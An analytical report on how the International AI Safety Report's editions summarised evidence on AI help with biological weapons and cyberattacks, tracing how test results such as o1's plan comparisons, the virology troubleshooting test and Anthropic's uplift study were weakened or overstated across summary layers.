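# How the International AI Safety Report summarised evidence on biological and cyber misuse for governments

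## What the report is, who writes it and what governments asked for

The International AI Safety Report is a review for governments of published research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how to limit that harm. Governments agreed to it in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal has chaired it from the start. The report covers only general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots.

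Two of the dangers the report covers involve people deliberately misusing AI systems, either to help make a biological weapon or to break into other people's computers. Companies and researchers test how much current models would help with either. The report's writers summarise the results for officials who may never read the original studies.

### The Bletchley Park mandate

The report was commissioned in a short statement, *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which the UK government issued as summit host on 2 November 2023. In it, the countries at the summit agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", the summit's term for the most advanced models. An editor's note lists 29 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union.

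The governments asked the authors to summarise the best existing research and point out where more research was needed, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations. They had to finish before the next summit. The UK chose Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's best-known prize), and promised to supply the staff.

The ban on new material matters a good deal for misuse, because when an experiment is missing, the writers cannot commission it and can only record that nobody has published one. In January 2025, for example, no developer or laboratory had released a test of how well novices do laboratory work when following an AI model's instructions.

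Governments wanted a summary because they have to make decisions before the science is settled. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its population unprotected.

### The editions

Five publications have come out of the mandate:

- 17 May 2024: the interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), with 75 experts. The UK government (2024) published it shortly before the AI Seoul Summit.
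- 29 January 2025: the 2025 report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, with 96 experts. It was ready for the AI Action Summit in Paris that February.
- October 2025: the first Key Update, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), on new capabilities and what they mean for several risks, biological and cyber ones included.
- 25 November 2025: the second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management. The date comes from the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025).
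- 3 February 2026: the 2026 report, the second full edition, with over 100 experts. The Chair's office announced it in a press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), before that month's summit in India.

The Key Updates were added to the original plan. In the foreword to the first one, Bengio writes that a yearly publication is too slow for a field where significant changes happen within months and sometimes weeks. Each full edition still has a cutoff date, and the writers considered no studies published after it.

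The 2026 report is also narrower than its predecessor. It still covers biological and cyber misuse, but it drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as separate subjects to concentrate on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its writers narrowed the scope partly to avoid duplicating the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio co-chairs that panel, which released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

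### Who does what

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules, dated 1 February 2024, for the interim report and the 2025 report. Under these rules, the Chair makes the final decisions on the report's scope, who joins the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version".

The Chair appoints the writing group, which drafts the text and whose members come mostly from universities and research institutes. The Chair also appoints the senior advisers, established researchers who guide the writers and comment on drafts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and the economist Daron Acemoglu were senior advisers for both full editions. By 2026 the drafting team had grown to more than 30 people and adopted a hierarchy: lead writers Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, then three chapter leads, core writers and the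 wider writing group.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates one member, as do the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), though the 2026 list has no American. The panel advises the Chair and gives feedback on drafts, and the 2024 rules call for at least two meetings per report. Only some members are officials. For the 2025 report, the United States nominated Saif Khan of its Commerce Department and the EU nominated Juha Heikkilä of its AI Office, while China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Once the report is finished, members "will share and promote the findings" at home, according to the panel notice on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages.

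The UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, hosts the secretariat that handles the report's administration. Staff at Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio works, share the work. The secretariat convenes the panel, collects its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It also advises the Chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience. The UK has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries choose a long-term host.

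Press releases and forewords tend to lead with the total number of experts, which was 96 for the 2025 report. Of these, 31 led or wrote the report, including Bengio. The other 65, about two thirds of the total, were 33 panel members and 32 senior advisers who advised on the text or commented on it.

Outside reviewers also read drafts. Industry reviewers of the 2025 report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and OpenAI joined the list in 2026. These companies build the models the report assesses, and some of the misuse evidence comes from their own tests. They have no vote, and in the 2026 process, according to Bengio and colleagues, the writers consider reviewers' feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate".

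### Two rules and a disclaimer

Every edition opens with a statement of independence. The interim report and the 2025 report each state that the independent experts, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion over its content". In the interim foreword, Bengio adds that the UK government's agreement to the scientists' complete independence was personally important to him.

The UK government claims on its web page for the 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that there was no industry or government influence over the content. That is too strong if commenting on a draft counts as influence, since government nominees and AI companies both commented on drafts and a secretariat in a UK government institute coordinated the edits. The 2024 procedures support a more modest but still important claim, that no government can veto a sentence. If the panel cannot agree,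 the Chair decides, and a member who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix. The report can therefore include a finding about biological weapons without all thirty governments agreeing to it.

The second rule is that the reports give no policy advice. Under the UK government's procedures, reports "will not make policy recommendations". Later editions add the word "specific". The 2025 report "does not recommend specific policies", and the 2026 report makes no "specific policy recommendations". This leaves some room for general encouragement, and the writers use a little of it, for instance when they call a more thorough method of assessing biological risk beneficial.

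Mostly, though, the rule leads the writers to describe a choice instead of giving advice. Many AI tools for biology are free for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers face "a difficult choice" between restricting these tools and supporting their development for beneficial purposes, but do not argue for or against controls. In the 2025 report, they similarly leave policymakers to decide how much caution an ambiguous risk deserves. The report gives no threshold for when a test result is bad enough to act on.

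The interim report and the 2025 report carry a disclaimer that the text "does not represent the views of the Chair", of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any government that supported the work. Taken literally, this is odd, because the same paragraph gives the Chair ultimate responsibility for the report. The 2026 wording, "does not necessarily represent", removes the oddity. Under either wording, the report is a collective product, so an official who quotes a sentence on cyberattacks cannot treat it as the position of a member government or assume that any one of the listed scientists would defend it.

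### Four layers of summary

The 2025 report states its findings at four levels of detail. The section text is the most detailed, with nine pages on biological and chemical attacks and seven on cyber offence. Each section opens with a Key Information box of a few bullet points. The ten-page Executive Summary covers the whole report and gives biological and chemical attacks five sentences and cyber offence three. The two-page Key Findings are the least detailed, and cover hacking, biological attacks, job losses and loss of control over AI in a single bullet point.

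Different readers probably stop at different layers of the report. A minister or journalist with a few minutes will read the Key Findings. The Executive Summary suits the officials who brief the minister. It was the only part that the UK government offered in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, so for officials who do not read English it was in effect the whole report. An analyst with a question about one risk can start from the Key Information box. The section text is for specialists and is the only one of the four layers with references, so a reader who wants to know which experiment supports a claim in the Executive Summary has to find the matching passage there.

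The 2026 report has a similar structure and keeps the boxes, but its opening summaries are shorter. The Executive Summary is three pages long, and one page of key developments since the previous edition replaces the Key Findings.

### The kinds of evidence

Most of the misuse evidence comes from a handful of test types, and they differ a lot in how much they can show.

A question-and-answer benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Testers put the questions to a model and report the share it gets right. For example, outside the misuse field, Bengio and colleagues use SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, to chart how reliably models recall facts. Benchmarks are easy to repeat with each new model, so they are good for showing trends. A high score on virology questions is evidence of knowledge, but growing a virus also takes equipment, materials and practical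 skill.

Some tasks, such as writing instructions for a laboratory procedure, have no single right answer. For these, testers can give the same task to an AI model and human experts, then ask graders which result they prefer. If the graders choose the model's version half the time, they have no overall preference; if they choose it more often, they favour the model. The graders judge only the text, so someone would have to follow the instructions in a laboratory to find out whether either version works.

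An uplift study comes closest to measuring what governments want to know. Uplift is how much better a person does a harmful task with an AI system than with existing resources such as the internet. Researchers give two groups the same task, or a harmless stand-in for it, and let only one group use the AI. If 30% of the AI group and 20% of the internet group succeed, the uplift is ten percentage points. Without the internet group, researchers couldn't tell how many of the 30% would have succeeded anyway.

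The result also depends on who takes part. In the 2025 report, a novice is typically someone with at most a bachelor's degree in the field, and an expert is someone with a PhD or more. Bengio and the other writers point out that the underlying studies are less consistent. Some testers count members of the public as novices, others reserve "expert" for people with decades of experience, and some define neither word. Two studies that both report uplift for novices may therefore have tested quite different groups of people.

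The standard hacking exercise is the capture-the-flag test. The organisers plant a weakness in a practice computer system and hide a piece of data, the flag, behind it. The solver, human or AI, must find and exploit the weakness to reach the flag. Scoring is simple because the solver either has the flag or does not. An attacker on a real network has no guarantee that a way in exists, and may face defenders who respond.

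A system card is a document in which a developer publishes its test results for a model, and it can contain all of the above. The developer usually chooses which tests to include and how much detail to give, so even when a system card is the most informative source on a model, it may leave out what an outsider would need to check the results.

Evidence of misuse is hard to summarise. Nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would mean building a weapon, and Bengio and colleagues describe even partial studies of weapons development as rare, expensive and limited by law and ethics. The 2025 International AI Safety Report acknowledges that key evidence on biological risk is often classified. AI companies hold much of the remaining data and share only part of it, sometimes withholding results altogether because they consider them too sensitive.

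## Which studies were admitted, and up to what date

The International AI Safety Report draws only on published research, so decisions about what to publish limit the evidence before the writing group chooses any studies. Much of what governments and companies know, particularly about biological weapons, never reaches the group.

### Evidence the writers cannot use

The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that three kinds of biological evidence stay confidential to prevent misuse: who might attempt an attack, which technical problems hold those people back, and how AI models perform in some safety assessments. Officials would probably want this evidence, and the report leaves policymakers to add the classified research themselves. An official with a security clearance may therefore be able to correct the report's account of the risk, but other readers can't tell whether the secret evidence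 would make the risk look larger or smaller.

The report cites a 2019 article on information hazards in biotechnology for its point about classified evidence. The article supports a general claim about secrecy, but it predates every language model in the section, so it can't show how much of the evidence about AI is secret.

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues also note that a researcher who tests whether AI helps someone make a weapon, or who publishes the result, risks breaking national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often test harmless substitute tasks instead, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria.

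The cyber sections of the two full editions have no similar warning about classified evidence. They probably should, since intelligence agencies watch state hackers closely but publish little of what they find. Most public evidence on how those hackers use AI comes from the companies whose products they use.

### Six signs of a good source

The introduction to the 2025 report commits the writers to citing only high-quality sources. It lists six indicators of quality. A good source:

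- makes an original contribution that advances the field
- engages thoroughly with the existing literature and interprets it accurately
- discusses possible objections in good faith
- describes its methods clearly and examines the choice of methods critically
- states the limitations of those methods clearly
- has influenced other scientists.

The International AI Safety Report does not say how many of the six criteria a source has to meet, or show how any particular source scored.

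In the same passage, the International AI Safety Report acknowledges that not all its sources are peer-reviewed, because the field moves fast. The cyber section adds 25 entries to the reference list, and only five of them come from journals or conference proceedings. Two of those five concern older events that had nothing to do with AI: the Stuxnet malware, which disrupted Iranian nuclear facilities, and the Heartbleed software flaw. Ten more are preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review. The remaining ten are reports, blog posts and web pages from companies, government agencies and other institutions. One of these is an Amazon user guide, which seems to meet none of the six indicators. The report cites it to show that auditing tools already include general-purpose AI.

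The biological section cites many more journal articles, but few of them are about chatbots. Its evidence on whether language models help people plan an attack comes from six sets of tests, none taken from a journal: two are from preprints, three from company documents and one from a report by RAND, a US think tank.

The sixth indicator, influence, also fits badly with a fast-moving field. One useful preprint in the biological section dates from 2 December 2024, three days before the cut-off, so it had no time to influence anyone. It reports that some of the software that checks DNA orders misses many dangerous sequences designed with AI, and that an update can catch about 97% of them.

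Nicole Wheeler, who co-wrote that preprint, also belonged to the writing group. Vasilios Mavroudis, another member, co-wrote one of the studies behind the main cyber chart. Percy Liang, a senior adviser, co-wrote Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks that appears in the same chart. Such overlap is difficult to avoid in a small field, because the people best able to judge the tests are often those who run them. But the reference list does not mark it, so readers have to match the names themselves.

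Bengio and colleagues leave the six indicators out of the introduction to the 2026 report. They write there that they draw on a broad range of evidence, and warn that the evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others. Readers of the newer edition therefore get less guidance on what counts as a good source.

### What the asterisk marks

The reference lists have marked industry work with asterisks since the interim report. In the 2025 report, an asterisk means that a for-profit AI company published the work, or that at least half of a preprint's authors work for such a company. The writers rely on the affiliations that authors list, and they warn that the marking is not exhaustive. The 2026 report extends the authorship criterion to papers of any kind and raises the threshold to more than half.

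Counting each reference once, the asterisks in the sections on misuse come out as follows:

| Edition and section | References | With an asterisk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, biological and chemical | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| 2025, cyber | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| 2026, biological and chemical | 81 | 18 | 22% |
| 2026, cyber | 92 | 32 | 35% |

These shares make the sections look more independent of industry than they are, because a count gives every reference the same weight. The system card for o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024, is one of the 70 biological references in the 2025 report. The biological section cites it nine times, more than any other source, and takes all six language-model measures in its chart from it. Of the six studies the section lists on AI's role in developing biological weapons, four have an asterisk, and the other two are from RAND and the UK's AI Safety Institute.

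The pattern is similar for cyber misuse in the 2026 report. Its table on whether AI has contributed to recent trends in cyber threats quotes 14 sources, 11 of which have the asterisk that marks industry work. All four references on the use of AI by attackers linked to nation-states also come from industry. This is partly because the company that runs a chatbot can see what its users type and a university researcher can't.

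Some industry work is also left unmarked. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs developed AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, and described it in *Nature*. The paper has no asterisk in the 2025 report, where the rule covers only company reports and preprints. It has none in the 2026 report either, although the new rule should include it.

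An asterisk is a reminder that a company might gain from playing down a danger or from making its model sound powerful. It does not mean that the result is wrong. But the Executive Summary has no reference numbers, so it has no asterisks. An official who reads only the summary of the 2025 report learns that an AI system sometimes beat human experts at planning biological weapons, but not that OpenAI ran the test on its own model.

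### Companies as sources and reviewers

At first, companies were only sources, not reviewers. In the acknowledgements to Bengio's interim report, the secretariat thanks five UK-based organisations for their comments, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the UK's AI Safety Institute. None of the five is a company. The 2025 report lists 14 industry reviewers and the 2026 report lists 18. Some civil society reviewers are also sources. RAND, for example, commented on both full editions, which cite its research.

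OpenAI is absent from the 2025 list of reviewers, which is awkward because so much of the biological section depends on its o1 system card. The company had no listed opportunity to correct a misreading of its results or press for gentler wording. Its competitors Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did review the draft, so they could comment on passages about OpenAI's model.

By 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse, and all three reviewed the edition that describes those decisions. Their review makes factual errors less likely, but it also means that the companies commented on an account of their own conduct. Neither full edition includes the reviewers' comments, so outsiders can't check what difference the comments made.

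### How much readers learn about each study

In the foreword to the interim report, Bengio conceded that this first attempt had no doubt missed evidence and perspectives, and promised to add more. According to the foreword to the 2025 report, the contributors had since worked to improve the scientific rigour of every section.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report only partly enables readers to tell strong studies from weak ones. It notes that OpenAI did not test whether o1 helps novices, and that details of the company's tests on mass production and delivery are unavailable. It also says that the scores in its biological chart are hard to compare because researchers calculate accuracy in different ways. It reports that a range of models gave no significant improvement over the internet for planning an attack, but does not give the number of participants in those studies. That number matters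 because a real improvement can easily fail to reach statistical significance in a small study.

A year later, Bengio and colleagues add the missing caveat that the earlier uplift studies had small samples and participants who may not have been representative. They are less critical of a newer uplift study with the opposite result, Anthropic's test of its Claude Opus 4 model on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. They report that the AI gave "substantial assistance", but not how many people took part or how large the difference was.

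The statement that larger studies are needed to confirm such results comes only later in the section. A reader who stops at the first passage will conclude that the old studies were weak and the new one was sound. The section does not contain the information needed to show that the new study was sound.

### The cut-off and the Chair's note on o3

For the 2025 report, the writers considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. The report came out 55 days later.

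In between, OpenAI announced o3, a successor to o1, and shared early test results. Bengio added a Chair's note at the front of the report to cover them. According to the note, o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On some of these tests, it outperformed many, but not all, human experts. It also made a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought was out of reach.

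None of the tests in the note's chart measures knowledge of biological weapons or skill at hacking. Bengio connects the o3 results to these risks indirectly, reasoning that they could matter for both because earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of biological and cyber risks. But OpenAI had not released the model, and there was no public information about how it handled open-ended real-world tasks. Bengio therefore concludes that no evidence was available to confirm or rule out major new risks.

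This conclusion includes no estimate of the danger, but officials can learn from the note that the risk sections describe an older generation of models. Bengio asks readers to keep this in mind.

A small dagger refers readers to the note at various points in the report, including the Key Information boxes on cyber offence and on biological and chemical attacks. The Key Findings bullet on hacking and biological attacks has no dagger, and neither do the matching items in the Executive Summary. Readers who had time only for these summaries were therefore less likely to see the request in the note and learn that the assessment had aged.

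In April 2025, researchers reported that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists they tested at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. The 2026 report includes this result.

For that edition, Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and the report came out about nine weeks after that cut-off. They did not apply the cut-off strictly, since the reference list includes a December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese language model, although they use it only as an example in a table of current systems.

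### What the Key Updates added

Without the Key Updates, the International AI Safety Report would have given governments no evidence newer than early December 2024 until February 2026, fourteen months later.

The first Key Update, in October 2025, covered the extra safeguards that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had added because they could not rule out that their new models might help someone create biological weapons. Governments thus had this information about four months before the next full edition. It still came late, since Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stricter safeguards, in May.

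The second Key Update, in November, used more recent evidence. One chart of how often attackers get past models' defences includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released about two months earlier.

Some of the speed seems to have come from a lighter review. The Expert Advisory Panel still gave technical feedback, but the acknowledgements list only three outside experts who commented, and no company or civil society reviewers. This is reasonable for a short text on recent events, but officials who quote a Key Update should know that fewer people checked it than a full edition.

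### How old the results were

The gap between the cut-off and publication accounts for only part of a result's age. OpenAI's system card for o1, dated 17 September 2024, was 79 days old at the cut-off and 134 days old when the 2025 report came out, and the tests had been run even earlier.

The table below shows how old some of the main results were at publication. It includes two not yet mentioned. The first comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which teams built AI systems to find and fix flaws in real software. The second is Anthropic's November 2025 report that an attacker had used its models to automate most of the work of a real intrusion.

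| Result | Published | Age when the edition appeared |
|---|---|---|
| **2025 report** | | |
| RAND's study of planning biological attacks | January 2024 | 12 months |
| Cybench hacking tasks | August 2024 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's biological tests of o1 | September 2024 | 4 months |
| Mavroudis and co-authors' cyber tests of o1 | October 2024 | 3 months |
| **2026 report** | | |
| Virology troubleshooting test of o3 | April 2025 | 9 months |
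| Anthropic's uplift study with Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 8 months |
| Final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | August 2025 | 6 months |
| Anthropic's report of an automated intrusion | November 2025 | Under 3 months |

These results are recent by the standards of scientific reviews, and a slower process with more peer review would have made them older. But AI developers replace their models within months. OpenAI had announced a successor to the model in its main biological tests before the 2025 report appeared. Anthropic had released newer models than the one in its uplift study by the time the 2026 report appeared, and that report's table of current systems lists one of them.

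The cyber results are mostly more recent than the biological ones, probably because a hacking exercise runs on a computer and can be repeated as soon as a new model comes out, while an uplift study needs participants and time for them to work. Uplift studies come closest to what governments want to know, but they take the longest to produce. Bengio and colleagues note that the earlier uplift studies quickly became outdated as models improved, and the same will have happened to the newer one. By December 2026, the most recent evidence in the 2026 report was a year old.

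## How biological test results became summary sentences

The interim report of May 2024 stated that general-purpose AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat". Eight months later, the 2025 report opened its biological section with growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to weapons development for both novices and experts. By February 2026, AI systems matched or beat experts on many tests of relevant knowledge.

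These statements come from different kinds of test, although when read together they look like a single measurement rising over time. The 2024 statement draws on experiments in which people planned an attack with or without an AI model. The 2025 statement relies on comparisons between a model's writing and an expert's, and the 2026 statement relies on scores in written tests.

### The interim report and the first uplift studies

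In the Key Information box of the interim report, Bengio supports the sentence about the threat by saying that the few available studies did not provide clear evidence that AI helps malicious actors obtain pathogens better than the internet does. That is a weaker claim, because studies that are too small or test the wrong tasks can miss real uplift.

The section text is closer to the evidence than the first line of the box. It describes the uplift as unclear and the findings as mixed, and notes that no existing study had tested whether AI helps people with practical laboratory work. An official who read only the first line of the box would have been more reassured than the section warranted, although that line also warns that future threats are hard to rule out.

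Two uplift studies had come out in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had about a dozen small teams play attackers and plan a biological attack over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Experts scored the plans for viability, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' scores.

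In the other study, OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, Patwardhan, Liu, Markov and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Graders marked the written answers out of ten. The average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher for biologists with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

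In a footnote, Bengio questions whether statistical significance is a good way to measure this kind of risk. The OpenAI researchers had raised the same doubt about their own trial. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. If 20% of people succeed at a task with the internet and 30% succeed with AI, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas OpenAI had 25 experts in each.

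Assuming no effect until the data show one is reasonable for most scientific questions, but it is harder to justify when the possible harm is a pandemic, because a modest uplift that a study was too small to detect could still matter a great deal. The footnote also notes that nobody knows how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Without that threshold, officials could not tell whether even a precisely measured uplift was dangerous.

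The Key Information box leaves out both doubts, as does the biological section of the 2025 report when it cites the early studies. Bengio states there only that a range of models gave "no significant improvement" over plans made with the internet. A reader new to the subject could easily conclude that researchers had looked for uplift and shown there was none.

### New tests in the 2025 report

The 2025 box sounds much more alarming than the interim one, but it isn't based on any new uplift study with a positive result. The main change since the interim report was that OpenAI had released o1 and compared the model's written work with that of human experts.

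Unlike uplift studies, these comparisons do not test people using the AI, so they can show that a model writes well about biology but not that reading its output helps anyone achieve more.

Bengio reports four main results for o1, all from OpenAI's system card:

| What OpenAI measured | Earlier model | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| How often graders preferred the model's plans to those of PhD experts | Not given | 72% |
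| How often graders preferred its laboratory instructions to those of PhD experts | 55% | 80% |
| Accuracy in finding errors in laboratory plans | 57% | 73% |
| Questions answered correctly about one late stage of weapons development | 15% | 80% |

A model can do about as well as experts on such tests without measurably improving what people produce. Graders already slightly preferred GPT-4's laboratory instructions to those of people with PhDs, and Bengio also cites a test in which GPT-4 correctly answered 60–75% of questions relevant to biological weapons. But when OpenAI gave GPT-4 to 50 people in its trial, it found no significant uplift. The newer model might be good enough to provide uplift, but the scores in the table don't establish whether it is.

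The 2025 report describes the most striking figure, the jump from 15% to 80%, in two ways. In the chart, 80% is the share of questions that o1 answered correctly. In the text, Bengio describes it as the success rate in a simulated task, and reports 100% in another simulated task at an earlier stage. Answering questions about a task is much easier than completing a realistic simulation of it. Since details of the tests are not available, the chart's description is safer to quote.

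The baseline also varies. The chart compares o1 with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, while the text attributes the 55% figure to GPT-4, a different model. To judge how fast capabilities were rising, an official would need to know which model was the baseline.

According to the same system card, the laboratory instructions often left out crucial safety information, such as when to wear protective equipment. The International AI Safety Report treats this as a significant concern because it could lead to serious accidents. The finding also qualifies the 80% preference rate, since graders can prefer instructions that would injure the person who follows them. The section text mentions the missing safety information, but the Key Information box, the Executive Summary and the Key Findings leave it out while still conveying that the model's text impressed experts.

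### The 72% result, layer by layer

The comparison of attack plans is the easiest result to follow through the 2025 report, because some version of it appears at nearly every level. It changes each time:

| Where | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Section text | o1's plans were "rated superior to plans generated by experts with a PhD" 72% of the time | The number of plans and graders |
| Opening sentence of the same paragraph | Language models write weapons plans, "improving on plans written by people with a relevant PhD" | The 72%, and the fact that one model produced the result |
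| Key Information box | New models write instructions that "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD" | The 72%, the name of the model and the graders |
| Executive Summary | An AI system "sometimes performed better than human experts with access to the internet" | The 72%, the name of the model and the doubt about novices |
| Key Findings | Recent advances have "generated new evidence for potential risks" such as biological attacks | Any comparison with experts |

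Even the figure in the section text is less precise than it looks, because the International AI Safety Report does not give the number of comparisons the graders made. The margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way with 50 comparisons and about 4 with 500. The figure also measures only how often graders preferred the model's plan, so a model whose plans were slightly better nearly every time would score higher than one whose plans were far better half the time.

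The paragraph's opening sentence covers chemical as well as biological weapons, although the OpenAI conclusion that Bengio reports concerns only known biological threats. It also generalises from a test of one model to language models as a whole.

The boldest claim is in the Key Information box. "Surpass" is unqualified, so a reader would reasonably assume that the models' plans are always better, when the graders preferred the expert's plan or had no preference in 28% of cases. The sentence also doesn't mention the graders, so it reads as if the plans had been shown to work better, although nobody had tried them. It does end with the caveat that the practical utility for novices remains uncertain.

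The Executive Summary errs in the other direction by using "sometimes" for something that happened nearly three times in four. Most readers would probably guess a much lower number. The summary also says that the experts had access to the internet. The section text does not say this about the experts who wrote the plans, and mentions the internet only when it reports that the expert evaluators could not find some of o1's details online. The phrase may have come from the system card, or the summary may have merged the two groups of experts, but a reader of the 2025 report cannot tell which.

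An official could therefore quote the same edition to support either the claim that AI plans are better than experts' plans or the claim that they are sometimes better. Readers who relied on the translated Executive Summary got the weaker claim.

Lack of space doesn't explain these losses. For example, the following sentence is about as long as the one in the Executive Summary and would fit in any of the layers: "In OpenAI's tests, graders preferred o1's written plans to those of PhD experts 72% of the time, but nobody tested whether novices could use them."

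The two-page Key Findings describe the result only as "new evidence". The one concrete detail they keep is that OpenAI raised its own risk rating from "low" to "medium", so a minister who reads only those pages learns how the company reacted to the tests but not what the tests found.

### What the 2025 report says about novices

Governments care about novices because novices outnumber experts. AI that mainly helps people with a relevant PhD adds to the abilities of a fairly small group, but AI that can substitute for that training greatly increases the number of people who could attempt an attack.

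The 2025 section's statements about novices are hard to reconcile. Bengio makes the strongest one early on, writing that the evidence suggests AI amplifies the risk by helping novices to "create or access existing biological and chemical weapons". Later, he claims only that tests show novices can gather information and develop plans faster with AI than with the internet alone. He then reports that a range of models did not significantly improve plans, and acknowledges that OpenAI did not assess how useful o1 is to novices. He adds that a novice with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out.

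Most of this can be reconciled, because AI could easily save a novice time without improving the finished plan. The exception is the early statement about creating weapons. Nothing in the section shows that AI gets a novice further towards a weapon, only that it gets them through the reading faster. "Suggests" softens the claim, but the evidence supports a narrower one about planning.

The Key Information box opens by stating that AI lowers some barriers "for both novices and experts" and later states that its practical utility for novices is uncertain. These statements are compatible if the barriers are to information. But an official who has to brief a minister in one line will probably use the statement about lower barriers, because it comes first and sounds like a finding.

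OpenAI had reached a firmer conclusion in the system card, stating that its o1 models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that requires hands-on laboratory skills which the models cannot replace. Luca Righetti challenged this in a blog post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

Righetti argued that the published results could not show that o1 was safe, without claiming that it was dangerous. On one test about laboratory protocols, the preview version of o1 did at least as well as experts. For another, OpenAI gave no human score for comparison. On a third, the model did worse than experts, but the experts had tools that the model lacked. A novice working with the model might have done better than the model alone.

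This criticism is fair, because OpenAI's argument depends on laboratory skill being the obstacle and none of these tests had a novice do laboratory work. The company may well have been right about o1, but it relied on a general belief about how hard laboratory work is, which it could have stated without running any of the tests.

Righetti's post appeared on 21 November 2024, two weeks before the evidence cut-off. The biological section of the International AI Safety Report mentions neither the post nor OpenAI's statement about non-experts. It does say that OpenAI "did not assess the models' usefulness for novices", which is closer to Righetti's view than to OpenAI's. Policymakers would have benefited from seeing the disagreement, because it concerned whether the best available tests could answer the question they cared about most.

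Bengio and colleagues list Righetti among the informal reviewers of the next edition, the 2026 report. They also cite a standard he co-wrote for reporting chemical and biological tests when they note that developers publish results in varying detail.

### The 2026 report: better than 94% of experts

The first Key Update, published between the two full editions, informed governments of the extra safeguards on new models. The 2026 report then updated the test results. Its best-known figure, which Bengio and colleagues put in the Key Information box, is that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

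The figure comes from Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who wrote a set of 322 difficult questions called the *Virology Capabilities Test*. Many include images, such as a photograph of an experiment that has gone wrong. Each expert received questions in their own specialities and could use the internet. The experts answered 22.1% correctly on average, while o3 answered 43.8% correctly.

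The 94% figure is o3's rank among the experts, not its score. The model got more than half of the questions wrong, but nearly all the experts did even worse. The result is still impressive and worrying, because the questions were meant to capture the kind of problem that holds up real laboratory work. But a reader who sees only "94%" could easily think the model almost always gives the right advice. A novice who followed o3's advice on problems this hard would often go wrong and would have little idea which advice to doubt.

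The interim report noted in 2024 that experts expected models that can interpret images and video to be better at troubleshooting, but that nobody had tested this. By 2025, the study had filled that gap, at least for written questions with images.

Bengio and colleagues go further and cite the test as evidence that AI can provide some "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people normally pick up in the lab. A written test can capture part of this by showing that a model recognises a common mistake from a description or photograph. It can't show that a beginner could describe the problem properly or correct it by hand.

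The section's main chart has a similar problem. It plots the best AI score on each test as a percentage of the experts' score, so 100% means the AI matched the experts. This makes different tests easier to compare, but it hides how hard they are. On this scale, the virology result would appear as almost 200%, although o3 answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. All four of the chart's sources are documents from the developers.

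### "Substantial assistance"

The phrase "substantial assistance" in the 2026 report is based on Anthropic's study with Claude Opus 4, which produced the first clearly positive uplift result in the series. Bengio and colleagues call the work a "real-world uplift study" of tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

Anthropic published the details in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and a Claude model. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% with Claude Opus 4. The Claude Opus 4 group scored about two and a half times as high as the internet-only group, a far larger increase than OpenAI had found with GPT-4.

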